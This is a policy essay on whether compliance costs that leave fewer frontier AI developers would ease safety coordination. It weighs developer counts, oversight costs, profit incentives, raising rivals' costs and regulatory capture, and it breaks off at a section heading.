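# Would regulation that leaves fewer frontier AI developers make safety coordination easier?

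## What the argument claims and how many frontier developers there are

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available. Lawmakers have begun to write safety rules for these companies, covering tests for dangerous abilities, protection against model theft, outside audits and accident reports. In November 2026, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and a new version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared the same week (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

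Complying with AI regulation costs money, and some of that cost is the same for small and large companies, so regulation may leave fewer companies at the frontier. Competition policy usually treats this as a drawback, but some writers on AI safety see it as a benefit, because a few developers might race less and agree on precautions more easily than many would.

The argument is that regulation raises the fixed costs of frontier development (those a firm must bear whatever its sales), that higher fixed costs leave fewer frontier developers, and that fewer developers can coordinate on safety more easily. Even if all three claims are true, the gain in safety must still exceed the harm from protecting the surviving firms and concentrating so much capability in so few hands.

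Much of this reasoning predates the current laws. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) observe that training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little. The average cost of each answer therefore falls as a company grows, and the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They add that concentrated producers may take better account of safety risks, because competition can push companies to deploy sooner and spend less on safety research. They weigh this against higher prices, inequality, regulatory capture and the fragility of an economy that runs on one or two models. However, they were mainly considering the fixed cost of training, and whether compliance adds enough to that cost to matter is a separate question.

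Whether a rule drives companies out depends on how much it adds to their costs, as some invented figures show. Suppose frontier developers equally share $66 billion a year, after running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Six companies can afford this, because each gets $11 billion. With a seventh, each would get about $9.4 billion, which is too little. A rule that costs each of the six companies $0.5 billion a year drives none of them out, because each still gets more than the $10.5 billion it needs. A rule that costs each $2 billion drives one out, and the remaining five get $13.2 billion each. Real companies do not share equally, and investors will fund losses for years, so the weakest company leaves first and may do so long after its income stops covering its costs.

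The argument's claims can also fail in different ways. If compliance costs are too small to push any company out, the rules won't produce the hoped-for coordination or the feared concentration by this route. If the costs do push companies out but the survivors race as before, the public gets a more concentrated industry without better coordination. Even a sympathetic reader who gave each of the three claims a 70% chance, assuming the claims before it, would give the whole argument only about a 34% chance, before weighing any harms.

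### One delayed release

Suppose developers A and B each have a model almost ready. A's testers find that its model sometimes helps with attacks on computer networks, so A delays the release for six weeks to fix the problem. B skips the tests and releases its model. During that time customers go to B, along with revenue that would have paid for A's next model. A's loss is a safety tax, which is the money, time or capability a developer gives up by taking precautions that a careless rival skips. Next time A may release early too. The two developers are racing when fear of losing to each other makes both move faster, or with fewer precautions, than they would choose jointly.

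Safety coordination would mean that both companies take the six weeks, by agreement or under a common rule, when neither would do so alone. A common rule is a limit or duty that binds every frontier developer. It removes most of A's disadvantage, but it also brings a compliance cost, which is the money a firm spends to meet a legal rule, for instance on audits, evaluations, security and reporting. If compliance costs every frontier developer $200 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion spends 1% of its sales on it, while a smaller developer, C, with sales of $400 million, spends half. Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, and it happens if C gives up or merges with A, or if the cost deters another company like C from starting.

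The same example shows the harms. The first is entrenchment, because with C gone, A and B have some protection from new competitors. The second is regulatory capture, since A and B may use their position to influence the next rules, or the officials who apply them, for their own benefit rather than the public's. The third is concentration of power, because if the models turn out to determine the outcome of economic or military contests, very few people or organizations hold the decisive capabilities and the resulting influence.

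Six weeks is a long delay in this market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If either company had delayed its release by six weeks, the other's new model would have been on sale for more than a month by then.

Having only a few companies, or companies that all want to slow down, does not guarantee coordination either. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed an essay calling for slower improvement in capabilities, but by early October new products were appearing as before, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Critics called the understanding a cartel. The October releases are weak evidence that the companies ignored the essay, because releasing a cheaper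 chatbot does not break a promise to slow capabilities. Fable 5.2 is stronger evidence, because it scored above the existing trend on a broad capability index, though its training may well have begun before September.

### Costs, caps and a single project

Quite different policies could leave fewer developers, but the argument here concerns only compliance costs. A costly rule may reduce the number of companies as a side effect, but officials don't set that number, and a newcomer with enough money can still enter.

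Under a legal cap or a licence quota, the state first fixes the number of developers, as some cities do with taxi licences, and then decides who gets a place. Even a rich and careful newcomer stays out unless a licence becomes available. The regulator's choice of licence holders and the risk that companies will lobby for a place matter much more than under rules that don't fix the number.

A merger into one state-backed project would end competition between companies within the country. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a US national project as a separate scenario from a lightly regulated world in which companies keep racing. Evidence about one of these policies applies poorly to the others. For example, a finding that a single project would be dangerous does not show that five companies are worse than seven.

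### Counting the frontier developers

The number of frontier developers depends on what "near the highest capability" means. One usable criterion is distance from the best score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a company is about 26 days behind for each point it trails.

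Anthropic and OpenAI share first place in late 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts both models at the top of the index. Most evidence places Google with them. Its Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points in October, when Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026) judged Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which Fable 5.2 overtook on a rival index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A strict count for late 2026 is therefore three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all from the United States.

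A broader count of frontier developers has to include companies further behind, whose scores are listed in Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026. The last column converts each gap in score into months, assuming scores rise 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model, June 2026 | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
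| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

Two of these companies qualify with a cut-off of three months, four with six months, seven with nine months, and all nine with a year. Five of the nine are American and four are Chinese. Nine is the better working figure for anyone who worries about racing, since a company a few months behind can still make the leader hurry. It is also less certain, because the top score has risen by about 13 points since June and each company keeps its place only through newer models. All nine have released newer models, but it is unclear whether the lowest-scoring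 companies are still within a year of the leader. xAI was the closest to the one-year cut-off.

Small differences in score should not decide who counts as a frontier developer. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*; by November Bogaart and colleagues listed the same model at 169, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress. A company can also fall further behind the top score while its own score stays the same. Google's Argon, at 166, was 3 points behind GPT-6 Astra's 169 and then 8 points behind Fable 5.2. Judged on Argon alone, Google would have met a six-month cut-off on 8 November and missed it on the 9th.

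The count also depends on which tests are used. On the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), at the end of October, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46. Three developers were within 10 points of the leader, and a cut-off of 12 points adds Moonshot. The firm had just replaced several of its tests, and it reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) had widened from 3 points to 12. An open-weight developer that seemed to belong to the leading group on the old tests therefore no longer did on the new ones. Most of the new index rests on private questions, which may have hurt models tuned to public ones. Rankings also depend on the effort setting. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from late November,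 reports that Fable 5.2 leads this index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at 62 one step down.

Blind votes by users give the strangest list. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the results, shows a top ten for late November with models from Google, Meta and Anthropic and none from OpenAI. The best Chinese model, from Moonshot, is 22nd but only 39 rating points below first place. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the leader would win 56% of votes between the two. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, is level with Fable 5.2, although the ECI puts them more than a year apart. These votes measure what people like to read, so they are a poor guide to which companies can build dangerous models.

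*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), puts the number of American firms that produce frontier systems at five to ten. The wide count gives five, the bottom of that range, and the strict count falls below it. The upper end makes more sense if firms are counted by features such as yearly spending on AI research, which Ball and Ramakrishnan want to use to decide which companies the rules cover. Several American firms spend heavily without being near the top of any index. The strict count has hardly moved in three years. Vipra and Korinek described the same three companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at the head of the market in September 2023. No American statute had singled out frontier developers by then, so something else was already keeping the leading group small.

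### Mergers, exits and entrants since October 2026

The best-known deals of the autumn did not change the number of frontier developers, because neither target was one. Meta bought Conductor, whose app runs several AI coding agents in parallel, as Dina reported in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (2026). Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, for $12.93 billion, and the deal still awaits regulatory approval, according to Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*. Exits are harder to see than mergers, because a company can stop competing at the frontier without announcing it and slip down the rankings. A large firm can also come to depend on another's models without a merger. In January, after delays to its own plans, Apple agreed to base its future models on Google's Gemini.

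New companies keep entering the field. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories in two years. Together they raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $8 billion. In early December, Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started another company, Discovery Loop, with $1.2 billion, according to *Startups* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, which credits the *Financial Times*.

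Most of these laboratories have yet to show a competitive general-purpose model, and money on this scale does not make a company a frontier developer. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has come closer than most. Its Inkling 2 Small ranked 28th in the November votes on front-end coding that IT之家 reported, one place above xAI's Grok 4.7.

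## The case that fewer developers would help safety

There are already few frontier developers, three on the strict count and nine on the wide one, and several writers on AI regulation see an advantage in that. They give four reasons. Regulators can watch a few companies more closely than many. A government can afford demanding oversight only if it covers few developers. Companies with higher profits can pay for more precautions, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many. However, most of these writers are describing the current number of developers, and hardly any call for a smaller one.

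### Monitoring

A regulator monitoring frontier development has to find out which companies are training large models, get access to their staff and computers, and check that they ran the tests they report. If it has 60 inspectors, it can assign 20 to each of three developers, but fewer than seven to each of nine.

Vipra and Korinek write that AI safety researchers consider a small number of developers easier to monitor, and they themselves agree that a highly competitive market would make monitoring difficult. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms build frontier systems, the law can keep track of them without a large and rapid expansion of government. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) adds that this depends on advanced models continuing to require large amounts of resources to train. *Certified Safe* (2024), which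 proposes approving the largest models one at a time, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, which would be convenient for inspectors.

This is a good argument for preferring nine developers to several hundred, but a weaker one for preferring five to nine. Inspectors examine models, training runs and data centres, and the number of companies is only a rough guide to how many of those there are. If Meta gave up and its rivals took over its chips and researchers, much of the same work would continue, so inspectors would have one fewer organization to get to know but nearly as much to inspect.

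Regulators also learn by comparing companies. *Certified Safe* lists knowledge of unpublished test results from models the regulator approved earlier as one of its advantages over the firm it is assessing. A regulator that has seen only one or two firms has much less of this knowledge and finds it harder to tell whether a company's excuses are reasonable.

### The cost of close oversight

Judging whether a model is safe enough to release takes more work than checking what a company is doing. One way is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A government reviewer then has to read each developer's argument closely and look for flaws.

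*Certified Safe* sets out a procedure of this kind, based largely on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. Before training a model above a size threshold, a company submits its plans, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities, and waits for permission. During training, the company and the regulator list the requirements and plan an experiment for each. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release, and monitoring continues afterwards.

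Agencies that work like this are large. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products in 2024, though it is responsible for around 30,000 products. *Certified Safe* expects an AI regulator to need far less, because few companies can afford to train a model above the threshold. It warns that each review would become slower and less reliable if there were many more firms.

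Suppose, for illustration, that each developer needs 40 specialists to review its models, at $400,000 a year each. Nine developers would need 360 specialists, at a cost of $144 million a year, or about 3% of the FDA's budget for medical products. Thirty developers would need 1,200, nearly as many people as the FAA's service employs. Going from nine developers to five would save $64 million a year, which is a small sum for a government and smaller still for the companies. The companies could pay it themselves, as industry fees already supply slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for medical products.

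Specialists are harder to find than the money to pay them. According to a figure cited in *Certified Safe*, about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, so needing 160 fewer specialists could matter even if the savings on salaries do not. But agencies also get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even as it approved more drugs.

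A government can also limit its workload by choosing which models the rule covers, without removing any developer. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training, which most AI companies fall below. But training becomes cheaper over time. *Certified Safe* reports a projection that matching the abilities of a model at that threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. A regulator who wants to cover every model with those abilities will then have to oversee many small developers, and one who raises the threshold will let their models through. Losing two or three of the leading companies would not help with either problem.

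The wealth of frontier developers matters as well as their number. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that regulators know less than the companies, and that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. It therefore favours requiring developers to work out adequate practices themselves, under close supervision. Companies then cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the regulator, but the paper argues that the handful of frontier developers, with market values in the billions, can cope with that uncertainty.

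### Higher profits and precautions

One argument is that higher profit margins let a company delay a release or employ many safety researchers, which a company that barely covers its costs cannot afford to do. Vipra and Korinek give an extreme version, in which a monopoly held by a responsible developer is preferable to reckless competition because society gains time to understand the technology and regulate it. They also mention that even a monopolist with no concern for safety tends to charge more and sell less, which reduces harm if each use of the product harms other people.

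However, being able to pay for a precaution is different from having a reason to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit. Such a company spends on safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. Suppose it can choose among three projects:

| Project | Cost | Value to the company | Harm it spares the public |
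|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | $1 billion | $3 billion | none |
| Better security | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | some |
| Longer testing | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |

With $1 billion to spend, the company chooses the training run. With $1.3 billion, it also improves its security, so here higher profit pays for safety. With $1.8 billion, it still skips the longer testing and spends the remaining $0.5 billion on more research or pays it to shareholders, although the public would gain four times what the testing costs. Extra profit therefore funds precautions that the company already had reason to take but couldn't afford. It funds other precautions only if the company's leaders care about safety for its own sake, as Askell and colleagues believe many do, or if courts and regulators make neglect expensive.

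Even the security project needs extra profit only if investors will not put up the missing $0.3 billion. Frontier developers seldom have trouble raising such sums. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, report that the leading companies put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars more from investors, into research and development. Some of that spending is on safety research, so the total does not show how much of an extra dollar a company would spend on safety. It does suggest that lack of money is not what stops these companies from taking precautions.

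Having fewer rivals can also make safety less valuable to a company. Askell and colleagues expect that a firm able to keep all later competitors out of its market would still have some commercial reasons to develop its systems responsibly, but weaker ones. Customers normally respond to an unsafe product by switching suppliers. A monopolist's customers can only buy less or go without, so it would lose fewer sales after an accident, though it would still face legal liability. In the example, the value of better security might fall from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion, which is less than the security costs. The company would then have no commercial reason to pay for it, even though it would have more money to do so.

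A company with weak rivals also gains time, which may be worth more than the money. Askell and colleagues note that the further a leader is ahead of second place, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. But this depends on the gap between the top two companies, and compliance costs are more likely to drive out the weakest one in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, and they would be just as close if xAI or Meta left.

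Goldstein and Salib have the most favourable view of profit in this industry, but for a different reason. They expect it to pay for better models, sooner. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to spur them on, but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent. With about four firms at the frontier and others close behind, Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may already be near that point. They are sympathetic to slowing AI development to reduce the risk of human extinction, but call it "orthogonal" to the question of market power and leave it aside.

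The argument that higher profit margins would leave developers more to spend on safety is weaker for anyone whose main worry is speed, because the same money could speed up development. Vipra and Korinek warn that a few large firms with monopoly profits could build up the resources for more powerful models faster than many firms with thin profits, and might also corner the supply of chips and talent. Goldstein and Salib doubt that such profits would last, because cheaper developers keep offering models about as good as the leaders' were six months earlier. The leaders would then have little time to spend the profits on anything, including safety.

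Another weakness of consolidation through compliance costs is that the survivors have to pay those costs too. In the invented industry described earlier, six companies share $66 billion a year in revenue, and each has $1 billion to spare. After the $2 billion rule drives one out, each of the other five has $1.2 billion to spare after paying for compliance. In general, if N companies share revenue R equally and one leaves, each survivor gains R/(N(N−1)) in revenue, which here is $2.2 billion. The survivors have more to spare than before only if the rule costs each of them less than that. A $2.5 billion rule still drives one company out, but it leaves each of the others with $0.7 billion, less than they had before.

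Under the $2 billion rule, each remaining company spends ten times as much on compliance as it gains in spare profit, so almost all the additional safety spending comes from the rule and would be required even if no company had left. The example keeps total revenue fixed. It would support the margin argument more strongly if five companies could charge higher prices than six.

### Reaching agreement

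A profit-seeking company will not pay for the longer testing in the table on its own, but several companies might each agree to it if the others did too. The simplest reason to prefer a small group is that it has fewer members who could refuse. If each company has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all accept is 73% with three companies and 39% with nine. Real companies watch each other, so one acceptance makes the next more likely, and the gap between three companies and nine is probably smaller.

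Larger groups may also need an agreement more. According to *Certified Safe*, developers skimp on safety mainly because the expected reward for being first to valuable general-purpose AI is so large, and having more developers makes the problem worse. A race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) partly supports this. In its calibrated cases, adding laboratories raises the total risk, even though each laboratory's share of research can fall.

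Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation: trust between developers, large shared gains if all cooperate, large shared losses if none do, little to lose if others cheat, and little to gain from cheating. The number of companies is not one of them. A small group may find it easier to build trust, because its members can get to know each other's habits, but two companies that distrust each other could easily cooperate less well than six that trust each other. It is less clear that a small group has less to gain from cheating, since a company that breaks a promise to one rival may take that rival's whole market.

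The present number of developers may not be too large for coordination. On 29 September 2026, all five American developers on the wide count and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The developers were few enough to agree on a text, though its value is not yet clear. The other four developers on that count are Chinese, and an American compliance rule would do little to remove them. If the rule drove out Meta and xAI, seven developers would remain, and the chance that all accept would rise only from 39% to 48%.

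### Who wants fewer developers

None of these writers recommends raising compliance costs to reduce the number of developers. Vipra and Korinek, who say most about the safety benefits of concentration, write that regulators should not decide how many companies there are. They want regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and, as a last resort, to break companies up. *Certified Safe* proposes subsidies for small and new firms, which the regulator could fund from the fees it collects, so its author evidently regards a loss of developers as a drawback of the scheme. Askell and colleagues want companies to cooperate on safety while still competing in research. Goldstein and Salib oppose most measures against market power in AI, but they want governments to regulate AI's dangers directly.

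Barnett and Scher, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are especially worried about racing. In their research agenda, they ask which light interventions could coordinate a country's AI projects and weaken the race between companies, though they would prefer an international system that could halt frontier development altogether. Among the possible futures they compare, they rate the risk of misuse as high if today's companies keep competing and low under a single US national project, but they rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the national project they have in mind would still be racing other countries.

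*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to calling for fewer developers. It proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would eventually carry out most or all of the largest training runs. Private developers could join, build smaller models, or build on others' models. By the paper's own account, this would be more bureaucratic than a market and might stifle different approaches to building AI. The partnership would reduce the number of independent developers by absorbing them, not through compliance costs.

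## The objection that costly rules protect incumbents

Many critics of AI regulation suspect that the leading companies want higher compliance costs in order to reduce the number of developers, though writers who see safety benefits in having few developers don't propose this method. In the critics' view, a frontier developer backs costly rules because they hurt its competitors more, and it can later use its influence to weaken the rules that slow it down. The public would then get fewer developers without the extra safety that supporters of the rules promised.

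### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the basic idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then have to charge higher prices, which lets the company charge more as well. Unlike selling below cost to drive rivals out, this does not require the company to lose money first.

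Suppose one large AI company sells 10 million subscriptions a year and five small rivals sell 2 million each, all at $100. The small companies only just cover their costs at that price. The large one spends $80 per customer, so it makes a profit of $200 million. A new rule then makes every company spend $20 million a year on audits. This adds $10 per customer for a small company and $2 for the large one. The small companies raise their price to $110, some customers cancel, and one small company closes. The large company raises its price to $110 too.

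| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $110 |
| Small rivals | 5 | 4 |
| Large company's customers | 10 million | 9.5 million |
| Its margin per customer, before audits | $20 | $30 |
| Its audit costs | none | $20 million |
| Its profit | $200 million | $265 million |

The higher price brings the large company an extra $95 million from the customers who stay, but the company pays $20 million for audits and loses $10 million of profit on the customers who leave. In general, the company gains whenever the price rise, multiplied by the number of customers who stay, exceeds its compliance cost plus the profit it loses on those who leave.

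This works only if the rivals that set the market price are much smaller. If each rival also had 10 million customers, the audits would add $2 to the price. The large company might keep 9.9 million customers and earn $197.8 million, slightly less than before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all very large, so a flat audit cost gives none of them much advantage over the other two. Any advantage would be over smaller developers and new laboratories.

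Companies can also have commercial reasons for wanting regulation that have little to do with rivals. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter article critical of AI regulation, cites American meat inspection as an example. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers fought to avoid paying for it and won, so the Treasury continued to fund the inspectors. The article cites the economist Patrick Newman, who argues that the new law also imposed federal compliance requirements on the packers' smaller competitors. The packers wanted the benefits of inspection at the lowest cost to themselves, and any harm to small rivals may have been an added benefit.

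### Exempting small companies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to this objection in an August 2026 post (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. His main example was SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety that Anthropic supported and that, he said, completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in an earlier bill, SB 1047. As passed in 2025, SB 53 still imposes some duties on smaller companies that train very large models, such as reporting serious incidents, but the heavier requirements fall on large companies.

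If an exemption means the small companies in the subscription example pay nothing for audits, the price stays at $100 and all five survive. The large company loses $20 million a year. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would therefore oppose the exemption or ask for a lower threshold.

But a threshold can also discourage growth. The smaller developer C in the earlier example had $400 million in sales and $200 million in compliance costs. A threshold of $500 million in sales would exempt C for now, but C would have to spend 40% of its sales on compliance as soon as it reached the threshold. It might stay below the threshold or sell itself to a company that already has a compliance department. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties as sales grow.

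If the exemption works as intended, small developers pay nothing to comply, so the rule doesn't drive them out and the number of developers doesn't fall. Someone who defends costly regulation by pointing to exemptions therefore can't also claim that it will make coordination easier by leaving fewer developers.

### Regulatory capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often comes to serve the industry it covers, because the companies have more at stake than anyone else. In the subscription example, the 17.5 million remaining customers together pay $175 million more a year, but each loses only $10, which is hardly enough to make someone write to a politician. The large company gains $65 million, so it could profitably spend several million on lobbying for the rule.

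In Stigler's classic version of capture theory, companies use the state to keep out competitors. Later researchers broadened the theory to include companies that weaken regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, lobbying that leads to a good rule is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that companies did not influence. Regulators also need some contact with companies, because the companies know the most about the technology.

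Capture that weakens a rule can be deadly. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts the failure of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated, that inspection reports were rubber-stamped and that safety records were false. The government abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones. The case shows how little a safety rule may achieve without honest enforcement, but it doesn't show whether having fewer drilling companies would have made enforcement better or worse.

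### How capture could undo the safety gain

Having fewer developers may make regulatory capture easier for the same reason it may make safety agreements easier: each developer gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a mandatory testing period costs the industry $900 million a year in sales, shared equally, and a lobbying campaign to abolish it would cost $150 million. With nine developers, each would gain $100 million from abolition, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With five, each would gain $180 million, enough to justify paying for the whole campaign. In practice, nine companies can split the cost through a trade association, so the difference is probably smaller than in this example.

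Agreement among companies also influences officials. "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus," an expert at a technical research organization told Wei and colleagues, adding that governments often defer to industry. Three companies can agree more easily than nine, and they may agree that a particular test is unnecessary. A larger group is more likely to include a company that disagrees and can tell officials why the others are wrong.

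The worst outcome would be a rule that keeps competitors out but no longer makes the remaining developers safer. If incumbents lobbied to make the whole rule cheaper to follow, newcomers could afford to enter again, and the incumbents would lose their protection. They would do better to keep the parts that are hardest for a newcomer, such as a long licensing process, and weaken those that delay their own releases, such as rigorous tests of each new model. Exempting models already on sale would have a similar effect.

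The people who write and enforce the rules may also depend on the companies for information or future jobs. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI resembles the nuclear industry in the 1950s, because few credible experts on AI policy are independent of the industry and would turn down a job there after leaving government. If developers merged, these experts would have fewer possible employers, so offending one would hurt their job prospects more. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government, funding researchers independently and limiting which jobs officials can take afterwards. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough. None of these remedies depends on the number of developers, so a government could adopt them before passing a costly rule.

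### Bootleggers and Baptists

People who support a rule for selfish reasons often have sincere allies. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help pay for the campaign.

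R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with advocates of AI safety as the Baptists and companies that already have compliance departments as the bootleggers. It cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% said the same of its benefits. A company that wanted protection from competitors would therefore find plenty of sincere support for regulation.

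The theory is more useful for examining a rule's details than for deciding whether the rule is needed. Drinking on Sundays might have been harmful whatever the bootleggers earned from the ban, and AI models might be dangerous even if Anthropic profits from saying so. But sincere supporters tend to care most about whether a law passes, while companies pay close attention to thresholds, deadlines and definitions, where a small change can decide which firms have to comply. The same company may also have both motives. Amodei could sincerely fear the technology and still prefer, among equally safe rules, the one that suits Anthropic.

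Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. Many people sincerely want AI to be widely available, and some companies earn more if it is. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from Nvidia, defends open-weight models by comparing them with the open-source software behind much of the internet. Nvidia also sells chips to the people who run those models. Open-weight models can hold down the price of closed ones because many companies can host them without paying to train them. Restricting them could therefore raise rivals' costs far more than requiring audits would.

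### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

The accusation of capture has come from several political directions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz as critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their rents (profits above what competition would allow). Doctorow, a writer and long-standing critic of large technology companies, made the case in his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In the podcast *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he defends open-source AI as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a handful of frontier laboratories dominated the industry. Fudenberg and Koh take the criticism as a reason to ask when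 profit-seeking companies might slow down without government help.

Others have raised this objection about particular companies. When Anthropic warned in 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating lawmakers into restricting open-source models, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture" in August 2026. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. From the left, The New Republic warned that the heads of AI companies have a financial interest in the rules they propose, but it still called for strict regulation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

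Most of these critics have interests of their own. Meta was promoting open models when LeCun defended them, and Andreessen Horowitz profits if its start-ups face fewer restrictions. Masnick (2026) points out that Marc Andreessen, the firm's other founder, has spent years on Meta's board, which weakens the firm's claim to speak for "little tech". Joe Lonsdale is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because he has invested in Anthropic. In September 2026 he warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). As a shareholder he would profit if the rules shielded Anthropic from competition, although he may have other investments that would suffer.

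Neither a critic's motives nor Amodei's settle whether their arguments are right. In his August post, Amodei objected to the assumption that regulation always leads to capture and concentrated power. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one, because the effect depends on what the regulation contains. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The comparison works for a regulator that is already fair, but it does little to reassure critics who expect capture, because they doubt that an AI regulator would stay fair.

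Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and that open-weight models mainly shift power towards whoever has the most computing power. If he is right, blocking costly rules would not be enough to keep the industry competitive, though a badly designed rule could still make the concentration worse.

### What policy experts saw

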